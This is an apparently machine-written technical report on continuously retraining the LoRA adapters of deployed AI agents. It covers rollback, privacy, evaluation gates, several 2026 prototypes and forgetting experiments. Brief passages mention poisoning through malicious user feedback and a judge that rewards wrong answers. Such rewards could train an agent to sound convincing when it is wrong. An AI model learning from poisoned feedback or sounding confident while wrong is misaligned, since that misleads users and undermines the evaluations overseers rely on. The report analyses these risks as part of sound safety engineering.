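# Updating the adapters of deployed AI agents continuously: safety, rollback, privacy and evaluation gates

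## What an adapter is and why it is usually trained offline

An adapter is a small set of trained weights that engineers add to a large language model to change its behaviour. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's output. The weights of the large model, called the base model, stay frozen while the adapter trains. One base model can therefore serve many purposes, with one adapter for drafting contracts and another for answering customers.

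Companies increasingly run language models as agents, systems that work through a task in several steps and use tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent in use leaves a record of what it tried and what went wrong. In continuous updating, developers repeatedly train the adapter on that record and deploy each new version while the agent keeps working. A few prototypes do this, but teams usually train the adapter once, away from the running system ("offline"), test it, and serve it unchanged until somebody starts the next project.

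### Low-rank adaptation

The leading kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, which are large grids of numbers. At each layer the model multiplies a list of numbers x, which represents the text so far, by a matrix W and passes on the result. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples) changes every number in W. LoRA leaves W alone and learns a separate correction to it:

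W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Engineers choose r, called the rank, to be far smaller than d or k. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands them to the d numbers of the output. The correction can therefore respond to only r independent directions in the input, and this restriction is why the adapter needs far fewer parameters than W.

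A 4096 by 4096 matrix W holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A each hold 4096 × 16 = 65,536 weights, so the adapter for this matrix has 131,072 weights, or 0.78% as many as W. The adapter's size grows in proportion to the rank, and at rank 2048 it would have as many weights as W itself.

Before training, A contains small random numbers and B contains only zeros. The product BA is therefore zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. *BaLoRA* (2026) still presents LoRA with BA starting at zero. The factor α/r, where α is a constant, reduces the need to retune other settings when engineers try a different rank r.

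In 2021, Hu and colleagues claimed mainly that LoRA saves storage, memory and training time. They tested it on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, adapting two of the four attention matrices in each layer at rank 4. The file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, a factor of 10,000. Training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and training ran about 25% faster. A hundred adapted models would take 354 gigabytes in total, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. They also claimed that LoRA matched or exceeded the quality of full fine-tuning. On a set of language-understanding tests, the small model RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 with LoRA and 86.4 with full fine-tuning, but the second figure came from earlier publications rather than a new run under the same conditions.

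### Merged and unmerged use

One way to serve a LoRA adapter is to merge it into the model, which means computing W′ = W + BA once and storing it in place of W. The merged model has the same shape and speed as the original. This was an advantage in 2021 because older adapter designs inserted extra layers, which Hu and colleagues found slowed GPT-2 medium by 20 to 30% when it handled one short input at a time. To change tasks, the operator subtracts BA from the merged matrix and adds the product for the next task.

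When the adapter is left unmerged, the server keeps W unchanged, computes Wx and (α/r)BAx separately, and adds the results. This requires some extra computation per request, but requests that need different adapters can share the same pass through the base model. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that such sharing is awkward after merging. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, names vLLM and SGLang as serving programs that hold many adapters in memory and run them at the same time.

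An adapter that changes every day is easier to manage unmerged. Each new version is a small file stored beside an unchanged base model, and the operator can keep the old file. To undo a merge, the operator has to subtract exactly the adapter that was merged, and because of rounding error the result may not match the original W exactly. Keeping a clean copy of the base weights avoids this problem but takes more storage.

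### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues left open how widely their quality result applies. Thinking Machines Lab tested this on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) in every condition. On small and medium-sized datasets of the kind developers use after pretraining, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning. It fell behind once the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity, and in some settings it also performed worse than full fine-tuning with large batches of examples, whatever the rank.

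In 2021, Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, for simplicity and efficiency, and many later papers did the same. Thinking Machines Lab later got much better results by also adapting the MLP layers, which hold most of a model's weights. The number of trained weights does not explain the difference, since on Llama 3.1 8B an attention-only adapter with 0.25 billion weights did worse than an MLP-only adapter with 0.24 billion.

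LoRA also takes less computation per training step. For a square matrix with N rows, full fine-tuning needs about 3N² multiplications for each token (a word or piece of a word). LoRA needs about 2N² + 6Nr because it never computes an update for W. With N = 4096 and r = 16, this is 67% of the multiplications needed for full fine-tuning.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an attempt, receives a score and adjusts. Even a rank-1 adapter trained this way matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information the scores contain. Each attempt's score carries roughly one bit, so training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplies about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights.

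By the same kind of count, an adapter that learns from an endless stream of text could run out of capacity. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work that puts the storage of a neural network at about 2 bits per weight, and estimates that text carries about 1 bit per token. At those rates the rank-1 adapter could memorise roughly 6 million tokens, which a busy agent might produce in a thousand sessions. Learning something general takes less capacity than memorising, so the true limit is probably higher. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models for customers, reached a limit when training adapters to write clinical notes. At 30,000 examples, adapters of ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning, while those of rank 8 and above kept up.

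These results all come from single training runs. They show that one LoRA update can be as good as one full update, but not whether that still holds for the fiftieth update in a series. A series of short runs may also need its own settings. Because B starts at zero, a new adapter changes slowly at first, and Thinking Machines Lab found preliminary signs that runs under about a hundred steps work best with a learning rate 15 times that of full fine-tuning, compared with 10 times for longer runs.

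### The offline cycle

A team usually starts by collecting examples of the behaviour it wants, correcting them, and removing anything that should not be in them, such as customers' names. It then trains the adapter in one run, tests it on held-out examples, releases the version that passes, and serves it unchanged. Each step depends on something staying fixed, such as the training data, the test examples or the released adapter.

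Curation depends on the examples resembling what the agent will meet in use, and on people having time to review them. Data from live use arrives faster than anyone can read it. The agent also helps to produce its own training data, because a version that avoids a tool will generate no examples of using it successfully.

Training is designed to end. When new data keeps arriving, the team has to choose between training the existing adapter further, training a new one on all the data collected so far, and adding another adapter on top of the existing one. These options differ in cost and in how easily the team can later remove a single update.

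Testing depends on the held-back examples giving the team new information, as they do the first time they are used. If the team picks among hundreds of versions by their scores on the same examples, it will gradually select versions that happen to suit those examples. Live use can also shift away from what the test covers, making a passing score less meaningful.

An adapter is released for one particular base model. Its matrices B and A are corrections to that model's weights W, so they no longer fit when the provider replaces the model.

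Serving the adapter unchanged makes problems much easier to diagnose. If the agent starts to misbehave and its weights have not changed, the cause lies in the inputs, the tools or the surrounding software. Freezing also keeps users from retraining the model, by accident or on purpose. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the publication Transformer, points out that if a model updated itself on every bit of feedback, malicious users could easily teach it racism. The drawback of freezing is that the model's knowledge goes out of date. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, by Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, describes a deployed model as a snapshot of the world at the time of its training.

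People outside engineering teams also expect a model's weights to stay fixed. In August 2026, Dwarkesh Patel argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that many proposals for regulating AI place their checks between training and deployment, a point that would no longer be meaningful if the model changed daily. He would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections of the companies. Alternatively, an operator can test every new version before release, so that each update gets its own small pre-deployment check. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a check can be both quick and strict enough.

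### Five requirements

This report takes its five requirements for a continuously updated adapter from *Continuous learning for agents is splitting into two worlds*, an unsigned explainer from May 2026: continuous, safe, reversible, private and eval-gated. The definitions below are stricter than the explainer's, so that an outsider with access to the system could check each requirement.

| Requirement | What has to hold | How to check it |
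|---|---|---|
| Continuous | The operator repeatedly trains on data from use and puts new versions into service, within a delay stated in advance, while the agent keeps working | Read the log: when the data arose, when a version trained on it went live, and whether service stopped |
| Safe | Every version in service stays within preset limits on harmful behaviour and on loss of earlier abilities | Run the same tests on every version and compare it with the original as well as with its predecessor |
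| Reversible | The operator can return the running system to an earlier version within a stated time (a rollback) | Restore an old version and compare its outputs on stored inputs with those it gave before |
| Private | One person's data has only a limited effect on the adapter, and other users cannot recover that data from it | Attack the adapter to extract or detect training records, or prove a bound on the effect |
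| Gated by evaluations | No candidate update (a newly trained version awaiting a decision) enters service without passing tests and thresholds fixed beforehand | Submit a deliberately spoiled adapter and see whether the gate stops it |

Safety and gating are easy to confuse. A gate is a procedure, and if its tests are poor, it will let harmful updates through and log them as passes.

Comparing each new version with the original matters because small losses add up. If every update lowers the current score by 1%, each version looks almost as good as the one before it, but after fifty updates the score is about 40% below where it started.

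The loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new is called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights take part in many abilities, and training on new examples changes those weights without preserving the old abilities. An adapter gives partial protection because the base weights do not change, so removing the adapter restores the old abilities. While the adapter is active, however, the model computes with W′ instead of W and may be unable to do some things it could do with W. Sources disagree about how badly large models forget. Bell and colleagues write that large pretrained models have shown less tendency to forget, while Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models forget more.

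A second measure catches changes that no test question covers. The operator keeps a set of stored inputs, called anchors, and compares the probabilities that the old and new versions give to each possible output. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an old distribution P and a new one Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. Identical distributions give zero. If the old version answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with 0.1, and the new version is evenly split, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two versions gives 0.51, so anyone who reports a figure has to state the direction. KL divergence also measures only how much the behaviour moved. An update that repairs a dangerous fault can score as high as one that creates it.

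Some of the requirements conflict. For instance, rollback depends on keeping old versions, but an old version may contain traces of data that a person has since asked the operator to delete.

### Learning in text instead of weights

Agents can already carry lessons from one session to the next without training. The agent or its user writes notes to a file, the developer edits the standing instructions (the prompt), or a program saves past conversations in a database and retrieves the relevant ones. In each case, the software places the lesson as text in the model's context window, the text the model can take into account at once. Transformer explains that when a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is generally using a separate store of this sort, and its weights have not changed.

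Text notes have large safety advantages over adapters. A person can read a note, see where it came from, correct it and delete it. Some of the information may remain after deletion because other notes may repeat or summarise it, but those notes are also readable and can be found by searching. An adapter has no readable line recording that a certain customer prefers refunds to vouchers. To remove that fact, an operator has to restore a version from before the training or retrain without the data.

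Notes have drawbacks too. They take up room in the context window and computing time whenever the model uses them, and summaries lose information. Patel complained on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025) that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo a hard-won optimisation after compressing a session into a summary, because the summary had left out the reason for it. An adapter takes up no room in the context window, however much information training has stored in it.

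### Do agents need weight updates at all?

In that June 2025 essay, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He compared relying on written prompts to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing down what went wrong for the next beginner. He argued that nobody would learn to play this way, however polished the instructions became. Patel saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into existing models, and gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as humans do by 2032.

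Two forecasters replied beneath the essay. Daniel Kokotajlo put even odds on the end of 2028. In his scenario *AI 2027*, developers fine-tune their model again every week, and eventually every day. Ryan Greenblatt thought that training on feedback could work much like human learning, but that models measurably lag in how much they learn from each example and how reliably they judge their own work. He added that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably have handled Patel's podcast chores if someone had made it an easy-to-use feature.

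Patel maintained in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that no job could be automated with a predefined set of skills. Two months later he put the point to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. According to Transformer, Amodei had said in August 2025 that continual learning might prove easier than it seemed, but in the interview he questioned whether it was needed. He argued that broad training gives a model more knowledge than any person has, that a million-token context holds what a person would take days or weeks to read, and that the two together "may just be enough". In programming, for example, he said a model reads the whole codebase and so learns what takes a new employee six months. He still saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two.

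Patel objected that programming is unusual because the codebase is already a written memory of the job. He also objected that models get worse as their contexts grow very long. Amodei blamed that decline on training models on short contexts and then serving them with long ones. He called it an engineering problem, which includes where to keep the KV cache, the intermediate results a model stores for text it has already read.

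By June 2026 Patel was giving the opposing case more credit. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he allowed that six months of work might one day fit into a context window, and said that how far skills from training environments would generalise was an open empirical question. He still concluded that lessons must go back into the weights. He argued that a KV cache that grows with every user does not scale, and that compressing experience into weights is part of what makes it general. By his August 2026 predictions, his doubts about whether such learning is feasible had faded, and he more or less took its arrival for granted and considered what would follow.

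Others are similarly divided. Transformer quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks models would transform the economy without it. Bell and colleagues defend repeated fine-tuning partly because it avoids the cost of long contexts. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin, whose start-up Engram is built on models that keep training, argues for training new contexts into the weights. Some engineers who want continuous updates doubt that LoRA is the right method for them, and Baseten's *Write small, learn forever* (2025) opens with that caveat.

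These exchanges contain very little evidence. The saxophone is an analogy about a physical skill, and Amodei's programming example comes from the field where written memory works best. A controlled comparison would help, with the same agent given the same experience as notes, as a long context and as an adapter, but none of the exchanges includes one. Amodei's position looks strongest for work that leaves a full written record, and Patel's for judgement that people struggle to put into words.

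If weights do turn out to matter, serving efficiency favours adapters over full copies. Patel estimates that a large model such as DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when more than 2,400 text sequences share the same weights at once. Serving a single user from a private copy of the whole model might therefore be a hundred times less efficient. Unmerged adapters avoid most of that loss, because thousands of users can share one base model while each request uses its own small adapter.

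## Prototypes that retrain an agent's adapter while it is in use

In 2026 several research groups built agents that retrain on their own use. Two connect to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that takes instructions through more than 20 messaging channels. A third trains a temporary adapter within each task, and a fourth keeps a set of permanent adapters and revises them between versions. Companies have started doing this too. Cursor, for example, trains its programming assistant on live use. The research systems differ mainly in what they train on, when they train, and what checks a newly trained version goes through before it reaches the user.

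### Training while the user is away

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that receives lessons written as text within seconds, while its adapter is updated only when the user is away.

Once the agent has failed a set number of times, a language model reads the records of those failures and writes short instructions, called skills. One skill tells the agent to make a backup copy before it changes a file. The software adds each skill to a library straight away. For each later task, it retrieves the skills that match best and puts them in the prompt.

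Attempts with no evident failure go into a training buffer, along with a score from a process reward model, which grades the individual steps of an attempt. When the buffer holds enough attempts and the user is away, a cloud service trains a LoRA adapter by reinforcement learning. The software then briefly interrupts the agent to swap in the new weights.

A scheduler starts training when the user seems to be away, which can be during the sleeping hours they have entered, during a meeting on their Google Calendar, or after a period without keyboard or mouse input (30 minutes by default). When the user comes back, the trainer saves its progress and pauses.

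The system also restricts which attempts the trainer may use. Suppose the agent overwrites a file without a backup and fails. That failure leads to the backup skill, which is included in the prompt from then on. If the trainer later used the failed attempt, it would penalise the model for a mistake that the skill already prevents. The system therefore labels every attempt with the version number of the skill library. It sends failures only to the skill writer, and whenever the library changes, the trainer discards every attempt with an older version number.

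This rule keeps the training data consistent, but it also discards successful attempts each time the agent gains a skill, so an agent that gains skills often may rarely collect enough data to train on. Xia and colleagues also write that the buffer can span several versions of the library, which seems to conflict with the rule. Their published algorithm swaps in the new weights as soon as training ends, without testing them first.

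They tried the system on 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays. Some questions were multiple choice, and others asked the agent to edit files, which a program then checked. Kimi-K2.5, a model from the company Moonshot AI, produced these results:

| Version of the agent | Accuracy, 30-day part | File tasks completed, 30-day part | Accuracy, 14-day part | File tasks completed, 14-day part |
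|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Skills only | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Skills and weight updates | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

On the 30-day part, skills raised accuracy by 6.9 points and weight updates added another 12.3. On the 14-day part, the gains were 5.8 and 12.7 points. Weight updates account for about two thirds of the improvement in accuracy and, on the 30-day part, all of the improvement in completed file tasks. Xia and colleagues did not test weight updates without skills, so the split might differ if weight updates were added first. They also ran the full system on only one model, with a single five-day training run.

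Weight training slightly lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions as the model shifted towards editing files. An evaluation gate based only on the overall score would not have detected this drop. The gains also shrank as the work got harder, and in the last week or so of the 30-day part, every version of the agent did about equally badly.

Each question in the benchmark came with the result of the previous one as feedback, but real users seldom give feedback so reliably. Xia and colleagues caution that the size of the gains may not carry over to real workloads.

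### Training on the user's next reply

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, let training continue while the user works. Serving, collecting, judging and training run as four separate loops, so that none has to wait for another. A single exchange passes through them as follows:

1. The serving program answers a request with the current weights.
2. The collecting loop pairs that answer with whatever comes next, which may be the user's reply or the output of a tool.
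3. A judge model reads the pair and scores the answer +1, −1 or 0. If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge also writes a hint of one to three sentences.
4. After 16 usable samples, the trainer updates the weights, sends them to the serving program at a set boundary and empties its buffer.

Under the judge's instructions, any request for a change counts as negative feedback. This catches many real mistakes, but when a user changes their mind, it also lowers the score of an answer that did what they first asked.

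Hints carry more information than scores. If a user writes that the agent should have checked the file first, the trainer adds that hint to the original prompt and asks the same model how likely each token of the answer now is. It then trains the model to behave without the hint more as it does with it. For each of the four tokens the model originally thought most likely at a given position, the trainer computes

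Δ = log p(token | prompt and hint) − log p(token | prompt).

A positive Δ makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The trainer limits Δ to the range −1 to 1, because a misleading hint can otherwise cause a huge change. If a hint raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, Δ is about 0.69 and is left unchanged. An increase from 0.01 to 0.5 gives a Δ of about 3.9, which the trainer cuts to 1. The trainer also generates three candidate hints and uses the one that changes the model's list of likely tokens least.

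Wang, Chen and colleagues describe sending updated model weights to the serving program and do not mention adapters, so their results probably come from training all the weights. The project's code repository, Gen-Verse's *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), lists support for LoRA training from 12 March 2026, two days after the technical report came out. Thinking Machines Lab's reinforcement learning results suggest that adapters might do equally well here, but those results came from training on scores, and hints give an adapter much more information to store.

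The users in the personal-agent experiment were simulated. A language model, Qwen3-32B, played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, all working on school mathematics problems. The student wanted answers that did not look AI-written, the assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted warm comments. Wang, Chen and colleagues counted the sessions until the agent's opening reply met the user's preference three times in a row. They compared training with Mem0 and Cognee, two memory programs that leave the weights alone. The averages over five trials were:

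| Method | Sessions needed, one model for all three users | Sessions needed, one model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Training on scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Training on scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Training on hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Training was faster than a text memory only when the three users shared a model. With a separate model for each user, training took 19.2 sessions for the student, compared with 13.4 for Mem0. Sharing a model is riskier for privacy, because one user's data then affects the answers other users get. The three users' preferences concerned different tasks, so they did not conflict. Sharing would be harder if users wanted opposite things from the same request.

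The experiment also rewarded surface features. For example, a comment counted as meeting the teacher's preference if it contained phrases such as "well done!". Before training, the agent's comment on one pupil's work only confirmed the answer. Afterwards, it wrote several sentences of praise and called a conversion from days to hours "brilliant work". A real teacher might find this excessive, but the measure would not detect that.

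Wang, Chen and colleagues leave two dangers for later work to address. Misleading or malicious feedback could poison the model, and a model trained on one person's use may contain private information that attackers want.

Other groups have varied the design. *CLaaS* (2026) also trains in the background behind a chat interface, but it keeps live attempts in a replay buffer so that training can use them more than once. *LOCAL* (2026) serves the model and trains its adapter on a single GPU in the user's own machine, so conversations need not go to a remote service. By comparison, Wang, Chen and colleagues used eight GPUs for a model with 4 billion weights.

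### A temporary adapter for each task

On long tasks, an agent that starts well may begin to repeat failed actions and lose track of what worked. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by training the agent during the task, a method they call agentic test-time training.

Each episode, or attempt at a task, gets its own LoRA adapter of rank 8. After every five steps, the trainer makes two small updates that teach the adapter to predict a piece of recent text, which can be the agent's latest message, the environment's latest response, or a short summary of progress. The adapter keeps these updates until the episode ends, when the software resets it.

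The serving program vLLM makes this practical because it can load a new adapter while running. It holds one frozen base model in memory and gives each of 16 simultaneous episodes its own adapter slot. Separate GPUs do the training and swap each new adapter into its slot in under 100 milliseconds, while the other episodes continue. A set of 140 tasks took 28.3 minutes with training, 1.9 times as long as the 14.6 minutes it took without. Running the same updates one episode at a time took 186 minutes. These figures measure only elapsed time, not the cost of the extra training GPUs.

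Swapping the weights does not update the KV cache, which still holds results computed with the old adapter. *LOCAL* treats those results as invalid after an update, and *LiveLoRA* (2026) proposes a way to convert them for the new version.

#### The self-training loop

Training on an agent's own output can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose an agent looking for a mug keeps opening the same empty drawer. Each time its latest message proposes opening the drawer, the trainer makes that message more likely, which strengthens the habit. SEAL, an earlier method, also has a model write its own training text, but a stuck agent keeps supplying the same text.

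Wang, Hao and colleagues found that repetition rose early in failed episodes and stayed high, while successful episodes kept producing new text. They respond by giving repeated tokens less influence on training. The weight of each token is

w = max(0.05, 1/(1 + f)),

where f counts how often a three-token sequence containing that token has appeared in earlier updates. If several such sequences contain it, the highest count applies. A new token has a weight of 1. One from a sequence that has appeared four times has a weight of 0.2, and after 19 appearances the weight reaches its minimum of 0.05. If the agent finally finds the mug, the words that report it still count in full, even inside an otherwise familiar sentence.

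The weighting kept the adapter much closer to the base model. In failed episodes, ordinary training pushed the KL divergence between the two above 2.0 in later updates, while weighted training kept it below 0.5.

#### Gains and comparisons

ALFWorld is a set of text-based household tasks with a limit of 50 steps each. The model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 50.7% of the time without training, 53.1% with ordinary training on its own messages and 55.7% with the weighting. On SWE-bench Lite, which tests whether agents can fix problems in real software, the success rate of the larger Qwen3.5-27B rose from 57.8% to 62.7%, and that of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 35.6% to 38.4%.

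The largest gains, 5.0 points on a test set of 140 tasks and 4.9 points on one of 150, each amount to about seven more solved tasks. They are averages of three runs and clearly exceed the reported standard errors. On ALFWorld, however, Wang, Hao and colleagues tried three sources of training text and picked the best for each model using the same test tasks. Someone setting up a new agent would not know in advance which source to choose.

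The method did little for the weakest and strongest models. Qwen3.5-4B initially solved about 2% of the ALFWorld tasks and stayed below 6%. Qwen3.5-27B was already steady on these short tasks and did not improve. Wang, Hao and colleagues conclude that training mostly helps a model keep abilities it already has.

They also ran a version of the comparison missing from the debate between Patel and Amodei, giving Qwen3.5-9B the same progress summaries either as text in the prompt or as training data for the adapter. The prompt version scored 49.3% on ALFWorld, slightly below the untrained agent, and the adapter version scored 54.3%. This favours training the adapter over putting notes in the prompt, at least for one small model on short household tasks. OpenClaw-RL's results for separate users showed no such advantage, though they concerned preferences that last across sessions.

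Discarding the adapter after each episode limits the damage from a bad update to that episode. An agent that can delete files could still do a lot of harm within one episode, and it starts the next task without anything it learned from the last.

### Adapters revised in rounds

Mind Lab's *Macaron-V1* (2026), released in August, does much less live training than the other systems but tracks versions much better. Its largest model combines a frozen base of 744 billion weights with four LoRA adapters, for chat, agent work, programming and building user interfaces. The chat adapter reads each request and chooses which of the four will answer. Choosing the adapter and summarising its answer for the others takes about 32% of the response time.

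Mind Lab improves the system in rounds. The current model proposes tasks that are too hard for it and attempts them, and an evaluator scores the attempts. Mind Lab then looks for failures caused by the prompts, tools and other software around the model, and tries changes to that software. Finally, Mind Lab trains the adapters on selected attempts.

A change to the surrounding software must pass an automatic test on the affected tasks, and a person reviews changes that touch tool access or safety limits. The agent can also save code for reuse, but later sessions can call it only after a validation run. MetaClaw, by contrast, puts a new skill into use without testing it.

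Training produces a fixed adapter file, which Mind Lab links to its training data, settings and test results. An operator could use this record to work out which update caused a problem. Mind Lab says that feeding experience from deployment back into training is "not an automatic online weight update", so Macaron-V1 does not meet the definition of continuous updating.

The main experiment on this improvement cycle involved no training. Mind Lab took 122 tasks that the base model had failed and kept changing the software around the model until it had solved each one at least once, which took 450 attempts. Of the two fixed set-ups Mind Lab tried on all 122 tasks, the better one solved only 11. This shows that many apparent gaps in ability come from the set-up, which is a reason to try changing the set-up before training an adapter. The experiment gives no evidence that successive adapters improve,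 and Mind Lab acknowledges that it has not measured this.

### The systems against the five requirements

| System | Continuous | Safe | Reversible | Private | Gated by evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaClaw | Yes, in simulation; trains in idle periods, with a brief interruption at each swap | No safety test reported | No rollback reported | No privacy test reported; training runs in the cloud | No test between training and release |
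| OpenClaw-RL | Yes, in simulation; trains after every 16 samples without stopping service | Poisoned feedback left as an open problem | No rollback reported | Private connection to the server; leakage left as an open problem | No test between training and release |
| Agentic test-time training | Within one episode only | Drift from the base model measured; no test for harmful behaviour reported | Reset after each episode | Separate adapter per episode; no attack reported | Repeated text counts for less; no test of the new adapter |
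| Macaron-V1 | No; new versions come in rounds | No standalone safety evaluation | Old adapter versions kept; no timed rollback reported | Uses de-identified product conversations; procedure and audit not documented | Automatic test for software changes; no fixed thresholds given for adapters |

The gaps in the last four columns matter more because the experiments were short. With an update every five steps, an ALFWorld episode allows at most ten updates before the reset. A run this short would not show small losses that add up only over hundreds of updates.

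Simulated users are also more helpful than real ones because they keep the same preference throughout and ask for a correction whenever the agent misses it. A real user may accept a wrong answer and say thank you, which OpenClaw-RL's judge would probably score as a success. If this happened often enough, it could train an agent to sound convincing when it is wrong. Testing for this would require checking the answers independently, over a long period and with many users.

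Detecting rare failures takes far more trials than these studies ran. Even if an agent had answered all 934 of MetaClaw's questions without a harmful action, its true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as 1 in 300, at the 95% confidence level. Privacy would be easier to test at this scale. Researchers could plant invented secrets in simulated conversations and try to recover them from the trained weights, but none of the four papers reports doing so.

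## Experiments on what a model forgets over a series of updates

Most evidence on forgetting comes from experiments on ordinary language models, not from the prototypes. Researchers train a model on something new, retest it on tasks it could already do, and count any drop in score as forgetting.

### Why a frozen base still allows forgetting

While an adapter is active, it adds BAx to a layer's usual output Wx (leaving out the scaling factor). Training adjusts B and A to improve the answers to new examples. Nothing in training keeps BAx small for inputs from older tasks, so the adapter changes the layer's outputs for those inputs too.

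If the team adds a second adapter, the layer outputs Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x. An input from the first adapter's task gets its old output only if B₂A₂x is zero, which usually means that A₂x is zero. Two office tasks that both involve reading emails will share many input directions, so the second adapter also changes outputs for inputs it wasn't trained on. If the team instead keeps training one adapter, the new values replace the old ones.

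*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) studies forgetting in a simplified mathematical model that treats LoRA as a small disturbance. The analysis suggests that forgetting sets in once the disturbance passes a certain size, and that there is also a threshold in the number of layers. If real models behave this way, a series of updates could look harmless until the accumulated disturbance crosses the size threshold.

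### Forgetting in a single run

The standard early comparison comes from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming or mathematics, using either raw text or questions with answers. They then measured forgetting as the average accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science, where a lower score means more forgetting:

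| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, raw text | 0.545 | 0.617 (rank 256) |
| Programming, questions and answers | 0.414 | 0.509 (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, raw text | 0.613 | 0.616 (rank 256) |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 0.559 | 0.567 (rank 256) |

LoRA reduced forgetting a lot in programming but hardly at all in mathematics. Part of the reduction came from learning less. After four passes through the programming questions, the rank-64 adapter solved 41.7% of the test problems, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% at best. A rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning's best result and still forgot less. Forgetting generally increased with longer training and higher rank.

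*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) confirmed that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning even when both fit the new data equally well, but at large learning rates LoRA forgot more. This could matter for frequent small updates, because Thinking Machines Lab's preliminary advice is to raise the learning rate for short runs.

### SEAL's series of self-written edits

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested a short series of updates with SEAL. In this system, Qwen2.5-7B reads a passage and lists its implications, and a LoRA adapter trains on the list. The model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

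Reinforcement learning improves the lists the model writes. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five lists. The trainer tried each list on the model, kept the one that led to the best answers, and trained the model to write lists more like it. The model answered 32.7% of questions correctly with no update, and 39.7% when it trained on lists written before the reinforcement learning. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, it answered 47.0% correctly following an update on a single passage.

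To measure forgetting, Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on eight passages, one at a time, and after each update asked it again about every earlier passage. Scores on the earlier passages fell gradually as updates accumulated, but the model did not collapse. The training did not reward the model for remembering, and SEAL has no step that can refuse a harmful edit, which *STABLE* (2025) tries to add.

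In a separate test, Zweiger and colleagues trained a model on 200 passages together in one run, and it answered 43.8% of the questions about them correctly. The set-ups differ in other ways, but the result suggests that much of the forgetting comes from training on passages one after another. Training on mixed passages adjusts the weights to suit all of them together. An agent that learns from each day's use gets that mixture only if the operator keeps the earlier days' data.

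### Sparse memory finetuning

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues at Meta compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and their own method over a much longer series of updates in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They replaced part of one layer in a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots. Each token reads 32 slots through each of four lookups, so most of the memory is not used for any one answer.

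Training all the slots that a new fact reads still caused forgetting, because some of them also support general abilities such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore ranked the slots with a formula borrowed from document search:

score = (share of this batch's reads that go to the slot) × log((N + 1)/(n + 1)),

where N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, here 1,000, and n is how many of them read the slot. A slot that all 1,000 batches read scores zero. For a slot that only nine of them read, the logarithm is about 4.6. The trainer changed only the 500 top-scoring slots and froze everything else.

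The model learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, with one training step per fact on a batch of paraphrases. Its score on Natural Questions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse method. A second series used 1,824 Wikipedia paragraphs. The model could learn these equally well with all three methods, but it again forgot much more with full fine-tuning and LoRA than with the sparse method.

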